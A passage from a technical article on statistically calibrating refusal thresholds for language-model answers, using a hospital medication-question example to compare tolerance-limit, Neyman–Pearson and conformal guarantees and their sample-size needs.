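The second row's threshold answers five more good cases but lets through one bad case in 15, which raises the limit to 27.9%. The limit is well above the observed error rate because 15 cases is a small sample. The hospital can't compare the rows and then pick the one with the best trade-off, because the 95% confidence applies to a rank fixed in advance.

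The 18.1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The ranking argument gives an average type I error of 1/16, or 6.3%, for a threshold at the highest of 15 bad scores. The limit is almost three times as high because it also covers calibration sets in which the top score happened to be low.

The hospital was also a little lucky to have enough bad cases, since it drew 60 questions without knowing how many would be bad. Not knowing the number in advance doesn't affect the guarantee, because the bad cases drawn are still a random sample of all bad cases, but the hospital needs at least 14 of them to set a threshold with a 20% target. If a quarter of all questions are bad, about one in three draws of 60 contains fewer than 14. To have a 95% chance of finding 14, the hospital would need to label about 80 questions.

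### When scores tie

The derivation assumed that no two scores are equal, but many scores for language models take only a few values. One common score is found by asking the model the same question ten times and taking the fraction of replies that agree with the most frequent one. That fraction can take at most ten values, so many cases will have tied scores.

Wilks's original result applied to continuous measurements. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, extended it to any distribution, including those with ties. Wald (1943) covered several measurements at once, and Tukey's *Non-Parametric Estimation II* covered regions of more general shape, but a threshold on a single score needs only the simplest version.

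Ties make the guarantee conservative as long as the system answers only when the score is strictly above the threshold. If every case had a random tag that broke ties between equal scores, the share of bad cases ranked above the $k$-th calibration case would follow the beta law exactly. The real system refuses every case whose score equals the threshold, including those the tags would have ranked higher. It therefore answers no more bad cases than the tagged ranking would, and $v(k)$ becomes an upper limit on the chance of a miss. Hulsman proves the equivalent result for prediction sets, with equality when all scores are distinct.

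This caution can make the system refuse every question. Suppose that on 12% of all bad cases the model gives the same wrong reply ten times out of ten, for a score of 1.0. The hospital has 29 bad cases and a 10% target. The highest score among them is 1.0 unless all 29 come from the other 88%, which has probability $0.88^{29}$, or 2.5%. In the remaining 97.5% of draws, the threshold is 1.0 and the system refuses every question, because no score can exceed 1.0. The rule therefore misses its target in only 2.5% of draws, compared with 4.7% for distinct scores. Refusing everything is the right result in this example, because even the next threshold down, 0.9, lets through 12% of bad cases. No threshold on this score can meet the 10% target and still let the system answer anything.

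Programmers can easily miss that the inequality is strict. Suppose four of the hospital's 15 bad cases had scored 1.0. The correct rule would refuse everything, but a program that answers when the score is *at or above* the threshold would answer every case that scores 1.0, including those four. The hospital would believe its limit was 18.1%, but with four of the 15 bad cases answered, the limit at 95% confidence is 51.1%.

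The hospital could restore the exact beta law by using the random tags in deployment as well. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, similarly break ties at random when a classifier gives two labels the same probability. But two questions with the same score could then get different treatment by chance, which would be hard to explain to a nurse. A score with more distinct values, which helped in the earlier phishing example, is usually better. The hospital could get one by sampling thirty replies instead of ten, or by breaking ties with a second signal such as the probability the model assigned to its own words.

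## Neyman–Pearson thresholds: limiting how many bad cases get through

A system can meet any limit on the type I error by refusing every question, so the limit needs a second aim beside it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied one for hypothesis tests in the 1930s. Applied to refusals, it tells the operator to keep the type I error at or below α and, among all the rules that do so, to choose the one that refuses the fewest good cases:

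$$\text{minimise the false refusal rate}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{type I error}\le\alpha.$$

Most methods for training a classifier minimise the total number of mistakes, which can work poorly when the rarer class matters more. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, used gene activity to sort 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, into high and low risk. Only 56 were high-risk. Three standard methods classified 31%, 53% and 60% of the high-risk patients in the test data as low-risk. A Neyman–Pearson method with a 5% limit on this error missed 3.8%, but it also classified 76% of the low-risk patients as high-risk, compared with 15% for the standard method that missed the fewest high-risk patients. A strict limit can cause many false alarms when the classes are hard to tell apart.

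The operator doesn't need to know what proportion of cases are bad. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* treats such proportions as unknown when it sets out the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

### The ideal score

Write $x$ for everything the system can observe about a case. The score that best serves the Neyman–Pearson aim is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often $x$ turns up among good cases and among bad ones:

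$$r(x)=\frac{P(x\mid\text{good})}{P(x\mid\text{bad})}.$$

Suppose the hospital's system can distinguish only four kinds of question, and the hospital knows how the good and bad cases are spread among them.

| Kind of question | Share of good cases | Share of bad cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Common side effect | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| Interaction of two drugs | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
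| Rarely used drug | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |

With α at 10%, the system can answer questions about standard doses and common side effects, which uses up the whole limit and answers 70% of the good cases. To answer some questions about interactions as well, it would have to stop answering some about side effects. For each percentage point of bad cases shifted from side effects to interactions, it would lose 5 points of good cases and gain only 0.67, so any such shift would reduce the share of good cases it answers.

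The Neyman–Pearson lemma extends this argument to any number of kinds. Let one rule answer whenever $r(x)>C$, with $C$ chosen so that its type I error is exactly α. (If many cases have a ratio of exactly $C$, the rule may have to answer some of them at random.) Let $a^*(x)$ be the probability that this rule answers $x$, and $a(x)$ the same probability for any other rule that meets the limit. For every $x$,

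$$\big(a^*(x)-a(x)\big)\big(P(x\mid\text{good})-C\,P(x\mid\text{bad})\big)\ge 0,$$

because $a^*$ is 1 where the second bracket is positive and 0 where it is negative. Adding this up over all $x$ shows that the likelihood-ratio rule's lead in good cases answered is at least $C$ times the difference between α and the other rule's type I error. That difference can't be negative, so no rule within the limit answers more good cases.

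Only the order of the scores matters. Rava and Gang point out that the probability of belonging to a class rises with the likelihood ratio, so either one gives the same decisions once the thresholds are adjusted. A confidence score that ranked answers by their true chance of being good would therefore be ideal, even if its values were very poor estimates of that chance.

Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for questions written in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for their patients by treating the genes as independent, but Tong and colleagues argue that it is hard to estimate with many features without restrictive assumptions. Tong and colleagues let the operator use any score. The high-confidence guarantee still holds, because the chance of a miss, $v(k)$, depends only on how the bad cases rank against each other.

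When a score separates good cases from bad ones poorly, the system has to refuse more good cases. Suppose the good and bad scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lets through 10% of bad cases. If the curves coincide, the system refuses 90% of good cases. It refuses 61% if their centres are one standard deviation apart, 24% at two and 4% at three. Improving the score may therefore save the pharmacist more work than collecting more calibration cases would.

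### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that produces a score, from logistic regression to random forests. It has five steps:

1. Split the labelled bad cases at random into two halves.
2. Train the scoring program on one half of the bad cases and all of the good ones.
3. Score the $n$ bad cases in the other half and sort the scores.
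4. Find the smallest rank $k$ for which $v(k)\le\delta$.
5. Set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of those scores, and answer only above it.

The last three steps compute a one-sided tolerance limit using only the bad cases. The split ensures that the score is final before it is applied to the cases that set the threshold. Taking the smallest acceptable $k$ keeps refusals of good cases as low as possible for this score and these data.

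An operator can also repeat the random split, train a scoring program each time and combine the resulting rules by vote. In simulations by Tong and colleagues, voting controlled the type I error and made the false refusal rate lower and less variable, but their proof covers only a single split.

The hospital's scoring program is already frozen, so the hospital can skip the first two steps and use all 15 bad cases to set the threshold. If it had to train the program on the same sixty cases, it would have only seven or eight bad cases left for the threshold. A 20% target requires at least 14, so the system would have to refuse everything. A small project therefore has good reason to use a ready-made score.

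Some data sets are too small for this method even without a split. *Neyman-Pearson classification* cites a data set of 181 lung-cancer patients, 31 of whom had mesothelioma. Missing at most 5% of mesotheliomas, with 95% confidence, would require 59 mesothelioma cases just to set the threshold. The paper also offers a variant with no minimum sample size, but it assumes the data follow a particular kind of distribution.

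For the hospital, with α at 20% and δ at 5%, the algorithm sets the threshold at the highest score among the bad cases. The system answers 25 of the 60 cases, all of them good, and refuses 20 of the 45 good ones. The good cases weren't used to set the threshold, so they give an independent estimate of the false refusal rate. Twenty refusals in 45 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%, and the pharmacist should plan for the system to refuse a share of good questions anywhere in that range.

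Tong and colleagues extend this calculation to every possible rank. For each threshold, their chart shows the highest compatible type I error and a range for the false refusal rate. They tried it on forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a killing began the following year in only 60 of the 6,365 observations. Judging by the chart, political scientists who wanted false alarms in at most 40% of the peaceful cases should accept a limit of about 20% on missed killings, with 90% confidence.

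They recommend the chart for choosing α when nobody has fixed it beforehand. But if α is chosen from the chart, the rank has not been fixed in advance, so it would be safer to draw the chart from older data, choose α, and then calibrate on new cases.

### When the operator may go looking for bad cases

A quarter of the hospital's questions were bad. If only a tenth had been, finding the 29 bad cases needed for a 10% target would have taken an average of about 290 labels, or 73 hours of a pharmacist's time. A 95% chance of finding 29 would have taken about 380 labels. At one bad case in a hundred, the average would rise to 2,900 labels. Most of that effort goes into confirming good cases, which don't affect the threshold. They do show how often the system refuses unnecessarily, but a few dozen are enough for a rough estimate.

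The operator can save labels by collecting bad cases separately, since their proportion in the calibration set doesn't affect a type I limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* treats the two classes as separate samples of fixed sizes. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* explains that an ordinary classifier's cut-off depends on the ratio of the two class sizes, so a sample with the wrong ratio gives the wrong cut-off. The Neyman–Pearson threshold avoids this problem because it comes from held-out cases of one class.

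How the operator picks cases within the bad class does matter. Suppose the pharmacy audited every reply the model would have given last year and found 400 bad ones. It can draw 29 of them at random, and the guarantee will hold as long as next year's bad cases resemble last year's. The enlarged set can't be used to limit the selective or joint error.

Choosing bad cases by score can break the guarantee. Suppose 80% of bad cases score below the median question, and the pharmacist checks only the bottom half of questions to find them quickly. However many bad cases turn up, their highest score will be below the median, so the system will answer at least the 20% of bad cases that score above the median. The formula would still give 95% confidence that the type I error is at most 10%. Checking only the top half would err on the safe side, because the threshold would be too strict and the system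 would refuse more good cases than necessary.

Among bad cases, the chance of being picked must not depend on the score. It can depend on the score even when nobody looks at the scores. If the hospital collects wrong answers from nurses' complaints, it will miss many that looked right, and those probably have high scores. A set of harmful requests that a filter has already caught has the same problem, because it leaves out the ones the filter missed. Picking cases from only one ward would be acceptable if bad cases on that ward scored like those elsewhere, but the hospital would need evidence of that.

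Separate collection also helps when some bad cases are worse than others. Tong and colleagues sketch an extension for three classes in order of priority, such as a dangerous cancer, a less dangerous one and a benign tumour, with a separate threshold for each of the two cancers. The hospital could set one threshold from wrong doses and another from all other bad cases, and answer only when the score is above both. To have 95% confidence that both 20% limits hold, it could allow each limit a 2.5% chance of failing, which requires at least 17 examples of each kind of bad case.

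### Applying the limit to language models' answers

*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to decide which questions a language model should answer. For each question, it starts from the hypothesis that the model can't answer correctly, and the system answers only when the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A type I error means classifying a hallucination (a false answer presented as fact) as truthful. The operator sets the limit on such errors, and the guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the data.

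The method works whether or not a model's internal workings are visible. Nie and colleagues also prove that it controls refusals of answerable questions under mild conditions, and extend it to handle some changes in the mix of questions. On question-answering benchmarks, letting models abstain improved accuracy by over 40%.

That improvement can be misleading, because a system can raise its accuracy just by answering fewer questions. On the hospital's sixty cases, the system would have been right 75% of the time if it had answered everything. It was right on all 25 cases above the threshold, but it withheld 20 correct answers below it. Comparisons of accuracy before and after abstention should therefore include the answer rate.

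A limit on the type I error also doesn't guarantee that most answers are right. Suppose a model would get 700 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the threshold lets through 10% of the wrong answers and half of the 300 right ones, users see 70 wrong answers and 150 right ones. Accuracy rises from 30% to 68%, but almost a third of the answers are still wrong. For a model that would get only 250 wrong, the same two rates give 25 wrong answers and 375 right ones, so about 6% are wrong. Guaranteeing users reliable answers therefore requires a limit on the selective error.

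Nie and colleagues say their method works for any number of human-labelled samples. The guarantee does hold at any size, but below the minimum it holds only because the system refuses everything. With ten bad cases and a 20% target, even a threshold at the highest bad score would miss the target in 10.7% of calibration draws. This exceeds the usual allowance of 5%, so the system can't answer anything.

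Choosing a score is also difficult, because existing hallucination scores perform differently from one model and data set to the next, as Li, Magesh and Veeravalli observe in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. They too treat detection as hypothesis testing. A hospital that wants to try several scores can do so before it calibrates, on labelled cases that are not in the calibration set.

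### Adding an undecided zone

When good and bad scores overlap, a single threshold may not keep both error rates low. If the two bell curves are two standard deviations apart, a 10% type I error means refusing 24% of good cases, however much calibration data there is. Rava and Gang use two thresholds instead. The system answers above the upper one, refuses outright below the lower one and leaves cases in between undecided. In the hospital, the system would tell the nurse it can't help when it refuses outright, and would send only undecided questions to the pharmacist.

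They then limit two error rates among the decided cases:

$$R_{\text{bad}}=P(\text{answered}\mid\text{bad, decided}),\qquad R_{\text{good}}=P(\text{refused}\mid\text{good, decided}).$$

They call these selective errors, but each is a share of one true class, while the selective error defined earlier is a share of all the answers given. Limiting $R_{\text{bad}}$ also limits the ordinary type I error, which is the share of all bad cases answered, because that share can't exceed the share of decided bad cases answered. In the bell-curve example, a rule based on the exact curves could hold both rates at 10% by leaving 19.4% of cases undecided.

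A real operator has to find the two thresholds from labelled cases, and there may be thousands of possible pairs. Some pairs will look acceptable by luck, and a search for the pair that decides the most cases will tend to pick one of them. Rava and Gang tested an earlier method that only required the observed errors to be within the limits. In their two main simulations, at least one true error rate exceeded its limit in 35% to 77% of runs.

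Their own check works like a bet that a pair's error rate is below α. Take the bad cases and one pair of thresholds. Let $e$ be the number of decided bad cases that the system answers and $k$ the number it refuses. The gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on an error rate $r$ somewhere below α. Each correct decision multiplies the fortune by $(1-r)/(1-\alpha)$, which is more than 1, and each error multiplies it by $r/\alpha$, which is less than 1. Averaging over all values of $r$ below α gives

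$$\text{fortune}=\frac{1}{\alpha^{e+1}(1-\alpha)^{k}}\int_0^{\alpha}r^{e}(1-r)^{k}\,dr.$$

With α at 20%, the fortune reaches 8.6 after 15 decisions with no errors, but only 2.0 if one of the 15 is an error. A pair of thresholds passes if the fortune for the bad cases exceeds a critical value $c$ and the fortune for the good cases exceeds its own critical value.

If the true error rate is exactly α, the bet is fair, meaning the expected fortune after the next case equals the current one. Such a sequence of fortunes is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a fortune that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever exceeding $c$. Rava and Gang split δ = 5% between the two classes, about 2.5% each, so the inequality would require a critical value of 39.5.

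The difficult part is covering every pair at once. Rava and Gang prove that one fair game per class is enough. They order the cases so that if a pair decides $m$ cases and its true error rate is above α, its fortune is no larger than the fair game's after $m$ steps. Such a pair can therefore pass only if the fair game exceeds the critical value at some step, and the chance of that does not depend on how many pairs the operator tries.

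Ville's inequality applies to any fair game, so it is more cautious than necessary for this one. Each step here is an independent event with probability α, and a short recursion gives the exact chance that the fortune ever exceeds $c$. The exact critical values are lower, which matters a lot in small samples. With α at 20%, a pair needs at least 24 calibration cases in each class to pass under Ville's value, but only 17 under the exact value. With α at 10%, the exact minimum is 35.

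The operator takes the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among all the passing pairs. This combination also passes, and it decides every case that any passing pair would decide. If the two thresholds cross, a single threshold can serve as both and still pass, leaving no case undecided.

Rava and Gang compared their method with two versions of Learn-then-Test, a general procedure that tests candidate rules and keeps those that pass. One version tests pairs in an order set by the training data and stops at the first failure. The other uses Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of candidates. In one simulation, the two classes formed concentric rings, with 100 calibration cases per class and both error limits at 10%.

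| Distance between the rings | Undecided, Rava and Gang | Undecided, Learn-then-Test in a fixed order | Undecided, Learn-then-Test with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 12.9% | 35.8% | 93.2% |

At a distance of 1.0 the rings touch but don't overlap, so a perfect score could have decided every case correctly. The 20.1% comes from training the score on only 200 points and searching for thresholds with 100 cases per class. The fixed-order version did badly because errors on the training data poorly predicted which pairs would pass, and it stopped at the first failure even if later pairs would have passed.

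The advantage is smaller when the score is easy to learn. With bell curves two standard deviations apart and 500 calibration cases per class, the new method left 42.2% of cases undecided and the fixed-order version left 42.6%. The best possible rule would leave 19.4%. The new method is also still conservative. In the ring simulation, at least one of its true error rates exceeded the limit in no more than 0.54% of runs, although δ allowed 5%.

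Weak scores leave most cases undecided even with plenty of data. Rava and Gang predicted whether 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, would have a recorded reoffence within two years, and used 4,000 of them for calibration. With both error rates limited to 25%, the method left 64% of the test cases undecided. With a 20% limit, it left 96% undecided.

The hospital's sixty cases are too few for this method. If the hospital splits δ equally between the bad and good cases, it needs 17 bad cases for a 20% target and has only 15. It could instead give the bad cases nearly all of δ, which is 5%. The check on bad cases would then pass if the system answered none of them and left at most one undecided. To do that, the system must refuse everything up to at least the second-highest bad score. It would then refuse 15 good cases, leave 5 undecided and answer 25, so it would get 15 of the 40 decided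 good cases wrong. That is 37.5%, far above the 20% limit. No pair of thresholds passes, so all sixty questions go to the pharmacist, whereas the single threshold let the system answer 25 of them.

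## Conformal thresholds: guarantees that hold on average

With a 20% target, the hospital's single threshold has to keep the type I error within the target in at least 95% of calibration draws, so the system can answer 25 of the 60 cases. If the error only has to meet the target on average, the system can answer 36. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides this kind of average guarantee.

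A conformal method normally gives each case a set of labels that contains the true label at a stated rate. To set a refusal threshold, the operator only needs to know whether the set for a new question contains the label "bad". The set includes "bad" unless the question's score would be unusually high for a bad case, and the system answers only when "bad" is not in the set. Coverage is the share of cases whose true label is in the set, so among bad cases it equals one minus the type I error.

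### From a rank to a threshold

The split conformal method trains the score on one part of the labelled data and calibrates it on another. By the ranking argument used earlier, a new bad case is equally likely to take any of $n+1$ places among the $n$ bad calibration cases. With the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of their scores, the system answers the new case only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places, so the mean type I error is

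$$E[R]=\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}=1-\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The operator wants the lowest threshold whose mean is at most α, which is the one with rank

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ in the formula matters in small samples. With 15 bad cases and a 20% target, $(1-\alpha)n$ is 12. A threshold at the 12th-smallest score lets through three of the 15, so the observed error is exactly 20%, but the mean true error is 4/16, or 25%. The conformal formula gives 12.8, which rounds up to 13, so only two bad cases get through. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the rounding never leaves the mean more than $1/(n+1)$ below the target, which is about 6 percentage points for the hospital.

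The rank can't exceed $n$, so the method needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ bad cases. That is about a third as many as a high-confidence guarantee needs at a δ of 5%.

| Error target α | Bad cases needed, average guarantee | Bad cases needed, high-confidence guarantee | Chance that the true error exceeds α, at the average minimum | Chance that it exceeds 2α, at the average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
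| 20% | 4 | 14 | 41% | 13% |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 39% | 13% |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 38% | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 37% | 14% |

The pharmacist would need about nine hours to find nine bad cases, compared with 29 hours to find 29. But as the last two columns show, a hospital that calibrates on nine bad cases has a 39% chance of ending up above its 10% target and a 13% chance of ending up above 20%.

The guarantee applies to whichever group the calibration cases represent, so limiting the type I error requires a threshold set from bad cases alone. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) tested this on 14 automatic checks of passport photographs, such as whether the eyes are open. They first set one threshold per check from compliant and non-compliant photographs together. The resulting prediction sets contained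 the true label for about 90% of photographs overall, but for only 37% of photographs with one kind of violation. When they calibrated each class separately, average coverage of violations was between 89% and 92% on every check.

Their results also show the guarantee's limits. Most of the reduction in false alarms, from 14.5% to 4.8%, came from training a better score, before any conformal calibration. When they tried to cover all 14 labels of a photograph at once by dividing the 10% allowance among the checks, nearly every photograph had to be retaken.

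### How far a single threshold can stray from the average

For the hospital's 15 bad cases and 20% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the third-highest bad score. The high-confidence rule, with δ at 5%, sets it at the highest.

| | Average guarantee | High-confidence guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the score of | Third-highest bad case | Highest bad case |
| Cases answered, of 60 | 36 | 25 |
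| Good cases answered, of 45 | 34 | 25 |
| Bad cases answered, of 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean true type I error | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Chance that the true type I error exceeds 20% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Chance that it exceeds 30% | 13% | 0.5% |

The conformal threshold allows answers to 11 more of the sixty cases, nine good and two bad. By the beta law for order statistics, its true type I error lies between 5.7% and 36.3% in 90% of calibration draws. The hospital gets only one draw and can't tell from the sixty cases what the true error is.

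The lower threshold saves the pharmacist 11 questions in every 60, but a 40% chance of breaking the 20% limit is hard to justify if the hospital has to defend that limit to a regulator.

More data reduce the size of the misses but not their frequency. This table keeps the target at 20% and δ at 5%.

| Bad cases | Let through, average guarantee | Chance that the true error exceeds 20% | Level the true error stays below in 95% of draws | Let through, high-confidence guarantee |
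|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 40% | 36.3% | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 43% | 31.9% | 2 |
| 60 | 11 | 45% | 28.5% | 6 |

The chance of a miss approaches one half as the sample grows, because the mean rises to the target and the distribution becomes symmetric around it. The two guarantees also become more alike. With 15 bad cases, the high-confidence rule lets none through, but with 60 it lets through more than half as many as the conformal rule.

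The same threshold can come with different guarantees. With 15 bad cases, the conformal rule for a 10% target also picks the highest bad score. The hospital could correctly describe that threshold as "10% on average" or as "at most 18.1%, with 95% confidence". Anyone comparing error limits from two papers should therefore check which guarantee each uses.

### Turning the average into a high-confidence guarantee

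In a 2012 paper on conditional validity, Vovk studied what a conformal predictor guarantees once its calibration set is fixed. Zwart cites that paper for a correction that uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the true one. To apply the correction, the operator subtracts a safety margin from α before using the ordinary conformal rule.

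The margin is too large for small samples. In Zwart's simulations, with α and δ both at 10%, it was 17 percentage points for 50 calibration cases, which is more than the 10% target itself. It fell below the target only at about 150 cases. The margin is this large because the inequality covers every possible threshold at once, while the operator needs a guarantee for just one rank.

Zwart's Small-Sample Beta Correction uses the exact distribution for that rank. The true coverage of a threshold at the $k$-th smallest score follows the law Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$, so the correction picks the smallest $k$ for which

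$$P\big(\text{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k)\ge 1-\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The left-hand side is $1-v(k)$, where $v(k)$ is the chance of a miss from the tolerance-limit calculation. The condition is therefore $v(k)\le\delta$, so the correction gives the same threshold as Wilks's method and needs the same minimum number of bad cases.

The correction lets operators use ordinary conformal software, which accepts a target but no failure allowance. It converts the operator's target and failure allowance into one adjusted target, $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$. For the hospital this is 1/16, so entering 6.25% instead of 20% produces the high-confidence threshold.

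Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues derive the same rule from the same beta law, and have released a program that works with a common conformal library. Their printed equation for finding the rank mistakenly sets the chance of a miss equal to the confidence level instead of the failure allowance, so anyone programming from the paper needs to correct it. They also run the calculation backwards to find what an existing conformal threshold guarantees with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, this gives the 36.3% limit found earlier for the third-highest bad score.

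Zwart's correction can also cover a fixed number of future cases instead of the true error rate. This is useful when an auditor will count actual mistakes. Suppose the auditor will look at the next 20 bad cases and object if the system answers more than four of them. With the threshold at the highest of the 15 calibration scores, five or more can get through only if the top five places among all 35 cases go to new ones. The chance of that is

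$$\frac{20\cdot19\cdot18\cdot17\cdot16}{35\cdot34\cdot33\cdot32\cdot31}\approx 4.8\%.$$

The chance that the true rate exceeds 20% is lower, at 3.5%, because the audit adds its own sampling variation. If the threshold were set at the third-highest score, the auditor would object 34% of the time.

Zwart simulated this kind of audit with 100 calibration cases, 100 future cases, and α and δ both set to 10%. The plain conformal rule exceeded the target in 41% of the draws, and the beta correction exceeded it in 9.6%, just under the 10% that δ allows. The correction based on the inequality exceeded it in only 0.04%, so it refused far more often than the operator's settings required.

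### Conformal risk control for the joint error

The type I error uses only the 15 bad cases. An operator who limits the joint error can use all 60. Conformal risk control extends the conformal argument to this rate. Give each case a loss $L_i(t)$, which is 1 if the case is bad and scores above the threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The operator takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

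The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a mistake. With 60 cases and a 5% target, the number of errors plus one can be at most 3.05, so the rule permits two errors. The hospital again sets its threshold at the third-highest bad score and answers 36 cases.

In this example, the system answers the next case wrongly only if that case is one of the three highest-scoring bad cases among all 61. Each of the 61 is equally likely to be the new one, so the average chance of a wrong answer is at most 3/61, or 4.9%.

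The minimum sample is still $1/\alpha-1$, but it now counts all cases. Sixty labels are enough for any target down to 1/61, or 1.6%. With 15 bad cases, the lowest possible average target for the type I error is 6.25%. The lower target doesn't make the system safer. The joint error is lower partly because only a quarter of the questions are bad.

The 5% limit still holds only on average. The hospital's threshold has a joint error above 5% whenever two or fewer of the 60 cases are bad and score above the ideal cut-off, which happens in 42% of draws. Allowing no errors cuts that chance to $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%. To be 95% confident that the joint error is within the limit, the hospital must therefore set the threshold at the highest bad score, where the system answers 25 cases.

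*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* describes a general way to get high confidence from an average guarantee. The operator splits the calibration set into parts, calibrates on each part and uses the strictest threshold. For a δ of 5% this takes three parts, and the proven limit is $e\approx2.72$ times the target used for each part. To guarantee a limit of 5%, the hospital would have to calibrate each part to 1.8%, which requires about 160 cases in total, compared with 59 for the direct binomial calculation.

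### Why the loss must move in one direction

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof of the method that shows what it depends on. The operator computes a threshold $\hat t$ from $n$ cases. Someone who also knew the label of the next case could compute $t^*$, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most α.

The operator's rule assumed the worst about the next case, so $\hat t$ also keeps the average over all $n+1$ cases within α. Since $t^*$ is the lowest threshold that does so, $\hat t\ge t^*$. Raising the threshold never increases any case's loss, so

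$$L_{n+1}(\hat t)\le L_{n+1}(t^*).$$

The threshold $t^*$ doesn't depend on which of the $n+1$ cases comes last. So, by exchangeability, the last case's expected loss at $t^*$ equals the expected average loss over all $n+1$ cases, which is at most α. The last case's expected loss at $\hat t$ can't be higher.

The displayed inequality fails if a higher threshold can increase a case's loss, so it does not cover the selective error. Angelopoulos writes the selective error as a loss for each case. The loss is α for any case the system refuses, 1 for a bad case it answers, and 0 for a good case it answers. The mean of this loss is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α. But refusing a good case raises its loss from 0 to α, even though refusing a bad case lowers its loss from 1 to α.

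In the hospital's data, the error rate rises before it falls as the threshold increases. With the threshold at the third-highest bad score, two of 36 answers are bad, or 5.6%. Raising it to just under the second-highest bad score makes the system refuse four more good cases, so two of 32 answers are bad, or 6.3%. Raising it slightly more makes the system refuse the second-highest bad case too, which leaves one bad answer in 31, or 3.2%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* points out that an earlier method searched for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which can go wrong when the error rate rises and falls like this.

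Applying the rule anyway can break the average guarantee. For the selective loss, the rule accepts a threshold when the number of bad answers plus one, divided by the number of answers plus one, is at most α. Suppose the score is worthless and 25% of answers are wrong at any threshold. With a 20% target, the rule accepts a threshold whenever the four highest-scoring calibration cases are good, which has probability $0.75^4$, or 32%. Any threshold that allows answers has a selective error of 25%, so 25% of the answers given across all calibration draws are wrong.

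Angelopoulos proves a weaker guarantee for the selective error, in which the target increases by

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of ranks by which the threshold can move when one case is removed. With 60 cases and a 5% target, each rank of average movement adds 3.1 percentage points to the limit, so an average of one rank raises it from 5% to 8.1%. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when the score ranks cases well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the data. The guarantee then depends on an estimate that is uncertain with only 60 cases.

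The allowance is even larger for losses with no special structure. Angelopoulos gives an explicit formula for independent cases and a fixed list of evenly spaced thresholds. For 60 cases and 21 thresholds, the formula gives an allowance of 26 percentage points. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, likewise find that the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$ for $m$ thresholds and $n$ cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. These results are of little use with a few dozen labels. An operator who wants to limit the selective error is better off with binomial certificates or conformal selection, a related method that tests each new case separately.

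### Refusals by language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* applied risk control to language models in 2024. A Gemini Pro model answered each question once and then sampled ten more replies. The score was the number of those replies that the model itself judged to agree with the first answer. One test used 4,000 questions about when a person could have visited a place. The target for the joint error was 10%, and the calibration sets ranged from 10 to 3,200 questions.

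| Calibration questions | Mistakes permitted | Mean joint error | Mean share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 15 | 0 | 4.0% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 8.8% | 12% |
| 25 | 1 | 4.5% | 31% |
| 60 | 5 | 9.2% | 9% |
| 3,200 | 319 | 8.2% | 12% |

These averages are rough because each sample size had only ten draws, but they are consistent with how the rule works on small samples. The rule permits no mistakes with 10 or 15 questions, so the five extra questions can only raise the threshold. With 20 questions it permits one mistake, and refusals fall sharply. Sixty questions gave nearly the same averages as 3,200, but averages don't show how widely individual thresholds vary.

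*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) measured that variation for models that reason step by step. The model writes 16 separate chains of reasoning for each problem. Each chain's final answer counts as a vote, with more weight for chains that a second program rates higher. The score is the winning answer's share of the weighted vote, and risk control sets the threshold, usually from 200 labelled problems.

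With a 10% target on grade-school mathematics, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 95% of problems and got 90.1% of those right. When every problem was answered, a simple majority vote was right 82.3% of the time and the weighted vote 87.4%. Much of the gain therefore came from the weighting, and the rest from refusals.

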